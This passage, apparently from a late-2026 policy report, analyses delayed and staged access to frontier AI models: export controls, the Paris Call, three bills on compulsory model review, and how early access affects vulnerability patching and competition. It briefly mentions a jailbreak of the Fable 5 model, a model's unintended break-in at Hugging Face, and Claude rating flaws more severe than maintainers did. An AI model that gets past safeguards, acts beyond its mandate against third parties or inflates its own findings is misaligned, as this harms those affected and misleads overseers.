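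The reply works well for a customer that wants the most capable model and is sure of getting it eventually. But the nine-month lag is one commentator's estimate, and RUSI cautioned that the evidence for a lag of months is open to challenge. If the lag were actually four months, ENISA's wait would have lasted three-quarters as long.

A single figure also leaves out large differences between tasks. RUSI found that some open models were approaching the frontier in hacking tests, although closed models still led in the hardest work of turning flaws into attacks. In Anthropic's tests after the June jailbreak, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A customer who needed only that kind of search would have had little reason to wait for the American model. The software around a model also affects results, and a skilled team with an older model can sometimes do better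 than an unskilled team with the newest one.

The comparison is least useful when the danger is that a model will be withdrawn. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. A company that uses a model to draft reports could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the controls did not cover. A hospital that had built the model into its admissions system might not have time to switch, and nobody could have told it on June 12 how long the outage would last. Such a hospital may reasonably keep a weaker open-weight model ready even if it prefers the American one.

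A delay of a few weeks is therefore more likely to lead to this kind of hedging than to wholesale switching. Hedging still hurts American developers, because customers with a working substitute can bargain harder and leave more easily. Repeated withdrawals, or waits as long as ENISA's for every new model, would give customers far more reason to leave.

### The Paris Call

In November, several governments that had been waiting for models signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the companies that make them. Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, in Paris and by video, to agree on the declaration.

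The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories, with the list still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI also signed.

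The Call gives signatory governments no right to early access. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore give American agencies a model first and withhold it from Canada and Japan until launch without breaking this promise.

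The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This might eventually help, because France could in principle make pre-release testing part of such a standard. But France would first have to adopt the standard, and the Dutch government classes the Call as a diplomatic statement, so a developer that refused to comply would face political embarrassment but no penalty under it.

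Governments without early access may gain more from the promises to share information. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include testing tools and methods. Norway could then read another country's findings on a model it had not received. They also "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to warn.

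Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The Call sets no shared limits on risk. The more serious weakness for delayed access is that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. American officials had requested or imposed the restrictions that kept models from allies, and the Call leaves them free to do so again. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

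### China's draft export controls

On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

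| Situation | US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | China's draft, October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer sends questions to a model hosted in the home country | Licence required | Exempt |
| A developer installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence required | Covered by the controls |
| Anyone uses model weights that are already public | Not applicable, since Anthropic keeps its weights private | Exempt |
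| A developer exports new open-source technology | Not applicable | Simplified licensing |

The difference in the first row matters most to ordinary foreign customers. Lutnick treated using a model as an export, whereas the Chinese draft treats only moving the technology abroad as one. Under the draft, a bank in Frankfurt could keep querying a Chinese company's restricted model, but the company could not install it in the bank's own data centre.

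This makes Chinese models look more dependable than Fable 5 did in June, which supports the substitution argument. But a hosted service still depends on its home government, and Beijing could change the exemption just as Washington could repeat its controls. The bank might also refuse to send confidential questions to servers in China, which would make website access of little use to it.

Open weights avoid both problems once the customer has downloaded them. But the customer also needs newer models, and even simplified licensing requires approval. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A ministry that chose Chinese open-weight models to escape American controls could therefore keep the version it had but might have to wait for Beijing's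 approval to get the next one.

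## Bills in Congress that would make review compulsory

Developers can legally refuse the review in Executive Order 14409. Three proposals in Congress as of early December 2026 would replace that choice with legal duties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

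### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began with a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they presented the week Trump signed the order. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they called the voluntary review an important step but said many people were asking whether the law could keep up. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft, but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers and fewer limits on state laws would be "an excellent first step".

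The FRONTIER Act, which the two members introduced in July, moved in that direction. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one a company uses only internally.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework.

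A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough, and can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

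Under this design, no government agency has to receive the model before release, and the developer does not have to wait for the verifier's approval. The revenue test would exempt a developer with $3 billion in revenue from needing a verifier, even if its model were very dangerous.

Trahan outlined a revised version of the July bill on November 19. It also covers the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors, and lets states set stronger rules, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill had three Republican sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), but Obernolte has not formally joined the new one. Trahan has said that she and Obernolte are still talking.

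### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, and independent verification organisations would test the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require them everywhere.

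Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the administration's current approach. But the Act would make permission a legal requirement, whereas the White House denied that GPT-5.6 had needed its permission.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no time limit for approval and describes no appeal. A time limit and an appeal would matter more here than under the FRONTIER Act, because a regulator could keep a model off the market by taking a long time to decide.

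### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The executive order's window, by contrast, does not cover internal use.

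Beyond regulating release, the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

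*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and civil penalties, but does not describe an appeal or a time limit for tests. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Most other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. By comparison, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within five months.

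### How each bill would treat the same model

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on March 1. It wants its engineers to use the model from March 5 and the public to have it on April 1.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer could keep both dates. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk on March 20, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary by March 23, and the Secretary could then stop the launch. Under the MONITOR Act, the engineers could probably start on time, since the approval requirement applies to release, but the public would have to wait for approval even if it came in May. Under the SAFE AI Act, the engineers, too, would have to wait for the government's tests.

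| | Present arrangement | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to take part | No | Yes, depending on the developer's size | Yes, for advanced models | Yes, for frontier models |
| Who examines the model or its safeguards | NSA, CAISI and other agencies | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| When | Before trusted partners receive the model | Continuously | Before release | Before internal use or release |
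| Longest wait | 30 days for the order's window | No routine wait | No known limit | No known limit |
| Who can block release | Nobody under the order | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The government, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Special appeal procedure | None | None known | None known | "Due process" promised, without details |

The FRONTIER column follows the July text except where the November revision is known to differ. The first column describes only the order, but officials also have other powers, as the June export controls showed.

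### Allies and early partners

None of the three bills is known to address sharing models with allied governments or to set rules for choosing which private users get early access. Hashim and colleagues describe no such provision, and the SAFE AI Act's announcement mentions neither subject. The 22 terms defined in the July text of the FRONTIER Act do not include "ally" or "trusted partner."

Its definition of "deploy" would still affect both groups. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending an unreleased model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing would therefore not count as deployment. Giving it to a bank to search the bank's own software for flaws probably would, so any duties that begin at deployment would apply as soon as the first private partner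 got access.

The MONITOR Act's effect on allies would depend on whether "release" has a similar exception, which would let British testers work while the American regulator was deciding. Without one, they would have to wait for the regulator's approval, and Congress would have made domestic-first access a legal requirement.

The SAFE AI Act would give American evaluators the earliest access to models, because they would already be working inside the company. The developer could still invite British testers to work alongside them, but officials objected to nearly the same arrangement in September. A short clause allowing developers to share unreleased models with named allied institutes during a review would remove most of the uncertainty about British access.

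### The September accord and outside auditors

While Congress considers these bills, the administration is relying on voluntary commitments that AI companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

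The White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams by the same date, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work without a common standard to apply.

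The accord's auditing deadline does not affect when the NSA, private partners or allies receive a model, because auditing a company is different from receiving its model early. An auditor looks at how the company works, for instance whether it ran the safety tests it promised and who has access to the model's weights. Much of that work involves records and interviews and can happen at any time of year. An audit might reveal that a developer skipped a hacking test, but it would not give a bank time to use the model to find flaws in its own software.

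The annual audit in the July version of the FRONTIER Act checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with weak rules could pass easily. For the largest companies, the bill therefore adds verifiers to judge whether the rules are adequate.

### Published rules and a day in court

Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge argued that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", in an analysis quoted by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Garcia wanted binding rules for models during development, before deployment and once they are in wide use. Such rules would also apply to a developer willing to risk the government's displeasure by refusing a request.

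A statute could also make the criteria public. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to publish proposed rules, take comments and issue final rules. The bill itself sets the size thresholds, so a developer can tell from its own accounts and computing records whether it is covered. Under the executive order, the NSA's threshold is classified, and ONCD has withheld the framework.

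Compulsory review would also give developers an agency decision to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company ask a court to overturn a final agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, even if the law behind the decision has no appeal clause. But Congress can remove that protection. The Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce cited in June, exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A model-review law should therefore state that developers can go to court.

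Courts would seldom rule in time to keep a model's launch on schedule. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June controls was still pending when Commerce lifted them. Court review is more likely to improve later decisions, because officials who expect to defend their reasons in court have to write them down.

### Slow reviewers and outdated rules

A compulsory review can take longer than a voluntary one if the agency lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in another proposed federal framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the capacity to keep up.

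Suppose CAISI can finish two reviews a month and developers submit four models a month. With a firm deadline, half the models would be released without a finished review. If models had to wait for review instead, the backlog would grow by two a month, reaching 12 after six months, and the last model in line would wait another six months. More money and staff would help in either case, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill does little to set up the office that would run its system.

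Private verifiers could add capacity. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in a defence of the June draft. But a developer would hire its own verifier and might look for a lenient one. The July bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence in certain cases, such as when its methods become obsolete. Developers have also objected to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

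State reviews could lengthen the wait for access. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that in November, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed emergency shutdown orders and a state power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. A developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still face an order from California.

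Fixed rules also become outdated quickly in a field that changes this fast. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, that model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it under the law. Vague terms also cause delays. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

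The SAFE AI Act would leave more of the detail to officials, who can change a safety standard faster than Congress can amend a law. This would also give them more of the discretion that critics of the current system want to limit. Requiring officials to publish and explain each change would preserve much of the speed while giving developers something to contest.

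## Effects on cybersecurity

Voluntary and compulsory reviews both delay a model for everyone outside the review. The usual justification is cybersecurity. Defenders who receive a new model first can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing, and the stated aims of Executive Order 14409 also depend on it.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint statement that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems may be months away instead of years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August. If attackers are only a few months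 behind, a 30-day head start is valuable, provided defenders can do enough with it.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has verified, reported and patched it, and users have installed the patch. The best public evidence on how long each step takes comes from Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), which covers open-source software, and from Anthropic's May progress report.

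| Step | Evidence from 2026 | Does it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month | Yes |
| Verify | By November 2, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 open-source findings | Only for a small share |
| Report | By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings | Only for a small share |
| Write a patch | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw, as of May | Often, if the maintainer has staff |
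| Install | Finders usually withhold details for about 45 days after a patch, to give users time | For software that updates itself |

Verification is slow because people do it. Six security firms reproduce each flaw that Anthropic sends them, judge how serious it is and write a report. They confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, including flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. Maintainers can be much harder to convince. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

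The two-week average for writing a patch is probably too optimistic. When Anthropic published that figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

An agency that gets a model on day 1 might find a flaw on day 2 and report it on day 8. If the patch takes two weeks, it arrives on day 22, which leaves eight days to install it before the window closes. That is enough time for a browser that updates itself, but probably not for a hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment.

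Releasing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. They can now use AI to write an attack on a newly disclosed flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Users who install patches slowly are therefore more exposed just after many patches are released.

However, attackers do not get an equal tool on day 31, because trusted partners come next under the order and the public version normally has safeguards. OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders keep their head start until attackers get around the safeguards, steal the model or obtain an open-weight model that is just as good. That could take months, enough time to patch and update a great deal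 of software. The argument for giving defenders access first therefore supports staged release as a whole more strongly than it supports the government's initial 30 days.

Government agencies with early access can search for flaws, but they don't write the patches for Windows, Firefox or Linux. While only agencies have the model, the developers best placed to fix most software have to wait for the agencies to report flaws or for their own access.

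Software makers can fix flaws quickly when they have the model themselves. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to companies fixing their own code, without volunteers or outside reports. A policy that put defenders first would give software makers the model on the same day as the agencies.

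More money for patching might help as much as earlier access. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including grants for fixing flaws in widely used projects (The Next Web, 2026). From January 2027, it will usually give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing details of a serious flaw, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The shorter deadline may speed up patches, but it could expose users of projects whose maintainers are overloaded.

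### What the 2026 figures measure

The number of known flaws has risen sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, attributes most of the surge to AI. The total includes flaws that people found with public models or without AI, so it doesn't measure how much early access added.

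Clubic also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If the total number of flaws doubled while that share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The share also excludes undetected attacks.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Microsoft had been in Glasswing since April, so early access may have contributed, but by October anyone could use a Mythos-class model with safeguards. The figure counts released patches, which many users may not have installed.

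The harshest assessment of Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, which reviewed the public ledger where Anthropic tracks its open-source findings. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched flaws on the same date, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes every flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. VulnCheck also stressed that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. The dashboard's count rose from 421 in September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) to 629. Patching is slow,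 but VulnCheck's figures make it look slower than it is.

The two companies also disagree about why duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 over the same two months. VulnCheck argued that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports are still waiting, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes many of the duplicates to Anthropic recording the same flaw more than once.

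Severity ratings are a more serious problem for Anthropic. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Counts of "serious" flaws that rely on the model's own ratings may therefore be much too high.

Neither the ledger nor the dashboard measures the benefit of early access. Both omit the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and both include findings from publicly available Claude models. VulnCheck tied 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This might mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had little use for them.

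A useful test would compare similar software makers, some with early access and some without, and count how many of each group's flaws attackers later exploited. None of the published figures comes from such a comparison. Mozilla's results come closest because they concern one company and one product, but they show the benefit of a better model rather than of early access.

### What the clearinghouse has done

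The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to help with the slow steps. When it launched in July, the White House said it was already receiving information about flaws and deciding which patches to prioritize, according to CyberScoop. Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes the results on through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

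Checking vulnerability reports before they reach maintainers could save maintainers a lot of time. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would have "real value if it is executed well". She also urged officials to establish a baseline for judging later whether the clearinghouse had helped. Public accounts of Gold Eagle do not give the number of flaws confirmed or patches sped up, so outsiders cannot yet judge its record.

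Moussouris doubted that the team at Carnegie Mellon had enough analysts, and thought reports might wait weeks or months. Such a delay would use up the whole 30-day window. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. He thought the government would be more useful telling operators about flaws and what to do about them. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a water company which of 50 patches to install first.

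### Shared patches and undisclosed flaws

A patch protects the software's users in every country. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website. Once the maintainers had fixed the flaw, a bank in Lyon could install the same patch as a bank in Chicago, without access to Mythos.

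Allies do not benefit when an agency keeps a security flaw secret for spying, because they remain exposed to it. American hospitals remain exposed too, although US officials can at least strengthen their own networks in other ways.

When a government agency keeps a software flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software remains exposed, including allies. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many hospitals were slow to install it. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted at least a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

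Keeping flaws secret is riskier when others have similar models. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic found that several models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. An agency can no longer assume that a flaw is too obscure for others to find, so even officials who care only about American security have a reason to report most flaws quickly.

### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in encryption

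A weakness in an encryption method is much harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. Thousands of products may use the same method, and each has to switch to another. That can take years, so a 30-day window is far too short.

In July, Anthropic published two such results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing because organisations were already moving to new methods and could test them before relying on them. Publication also let others check the work. Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone could run the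 HAWK attack and see whether it recovered keys, while the subtler AES result needed expert scrutiny.

Developers handled later discoveries more secretly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption in use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

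The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further cryptography research to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies announced no pause. They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. The NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

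Officials had good reason to keep the technical details private, because nobody could replace the affected encryption within weeks. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so an ally might worry if only the US government understood a weakness in the ally's banking systems. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a working attack.

The NSA published a warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption, and VandeHei reported that it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. An allied bank can follow that advice without knowing what the weakness is, but the bank's government cannot check how urgent the danger is or whether the advice covers every system it uses.

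Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third, perhaps in China, could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country. A sensible compromise would be to brief trusted allied agencies on the details and tell everyone else only what to replace.

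### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has given vetted security companies limited early access to details of software flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Depending on the company, the details arrive from about a day to two weeks before Microsoft releases the patches. The companies use the time to write rules that detect attacks, so their customers have some protection before they install the patch.

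The programme came under suspicion in July 2025, when hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that members had received warnings on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on July 7, the day before it released its patches. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the information. The timing suggested a leak but did not prove one, since a researcher had already demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in May.

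In August 2025, Microsoft stopped sharing code that demonstrates an attack with companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg. Those companies would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch.

Early access to a model is riskier than an early warning from Microsoft in one respect, because someone who misuses the model can keep finding flaws that have no patch, whereas a leaked warning concerns a particular flaw whose patch is nearly ready. But a developer can cut off a customer who queries the model on its servers, while Microsoft can't take back a warning it has already sent.

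Microsoft's restriction is still a useful precedent because it addressed a specific risk, that a member would have to pass on what it learned, and reduced the member's access instead of ending it. A similar rule for frontier models could admit allied companies and testers but exclude companies that must report their findings to a hostile government. The US government's June list for Mythos 5, by contrast, left out every foreign organisation.

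### Which security firms gain and lose

Large security companies with early access from more than one developer benefit most clearly. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. They can fix their own products first, learn what the new attacks look like and update their detection tools before customers ask for protection. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Quartz (2026) reported that the company publicly credited Mythos for the volume of flaws it found. This publicity also helps the company market its security products.

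Other firms can profit without getting a model early. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have set up a service to coordinate fixes, and Chainguard has set up its own. As people find more flaws, customers need more help deciding what to patch. VulnCheck may also benefit, since demand for vulnerability data should grow with the number of vulnerabilities.

Small firms that search customers' software for flaws are more likely to lose business. Suppose two such firms compete to test a bank's payment system, and only one has access to Mythos. The bank will probably choose the firm with the better tool, even if the other's staff are more skilled. Firms outside the United States were at a further disadvantage in late June, when only American organisations could use Mythos 5.

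Later changes have reduced the gap. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic allowed Glasswing partners to share their findings outside the programme. Those findings help excluded firms protect their customers, though the firms still can't search for new flaws with the same model. Since October, excluded firms have also been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier of access.

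AI developers may become the biggest competitors of small firms that scan code for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product that scans a customer's code, explains each flaw and drafts instructions for a patch. A small scanning firm may therefore have to rent its model from a company that sells a rival product and can use newer models first. Government officials could limit this conflict of interest by helping to choose partners, but only if they published criteria that a small firm could meet.

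The effect of early access on security companies' sales is uncertain. Many customers buy security software on contracts of a year or more, so a single 30-day lead may win few of them. A company that gets every new model first has a larger advantage, because it can promise customers that its tools will always be ahead.

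## Effects on trading and logistics

Banks, trading firms and freight carriers compete partly on the quality of their tools. If a delay affects them all equally, each loses some time, but if only some have to wait, business can move from them to those that don't. The evidence for this is fairly good on banks, but there is little on trading firms and almost none on logistics.

### Agencies, partners and competitors

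Government agencies do not compete with banks or shipping companies, so while only agencies have a model, no company falls behind its competitors. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) makes this point about the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 and adds two exceptions. A company can lose ground if a competitor gets the model early as a trusted partner. It can also suffer if it urgently needs something in the new model, such as a fix for a known flaw, which the developer may have finished a month before customers can use it.

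Suppose agencies receive a model on March 1, Bank A receives it as a trusted partner on March 31, and Bank B receives it with the public on May 30. Bank B gets the model 90 days after the agencies but only 60 days after Bank A. If the agencies finished their tests in ten days, both banks could have the model sooner, but the gap between them would still be 60 days. For competition, the government's window therefore matters less than the time between partner access and public release, which the order does not limit.

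The advantage from early access lasts if a firm gains something it can keep once everyone has the model. A bank that uses the model to win a five-year contract keeps the contract. If it only uses the model to write client reports faster, it loses that advantage soon after the public release, when its competitors can do the same.

Public bodies do not always get early access. The Federal Reserve helped warn banks about Mythos Preview in April but was still trying to get it on July 15, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Fed chairman Kevin Warsh told the Senate that day. Five large banks had been testing the model since April. But *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson et al., 2026) reported in May that regulators as well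 as banks were testing "the new technology". Both accounts could be right if the Fed was testing other models, or if only the other regulator in that story, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had Mythos.

### How far behind a delay leaves a firm

The testing organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 109.6 days. If progress is smooth, the newest model can handle tasks 2^(*d*/109.6) times as long as a model from *d* days earlier can.

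A delay can also be measured against the time a model stays the newest. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on June 9 and replaced it with Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 12 weeks later. The table shows both measures. Its third column assumes the newest model has a horizon of 27 hours, the highest METR reported for public models in November.

| Delay | Extra task length the newest model can handle | Horizon of the late firm's model | Share of Mythos 5's 12 weeks as the newest |
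|---|---|---|---|
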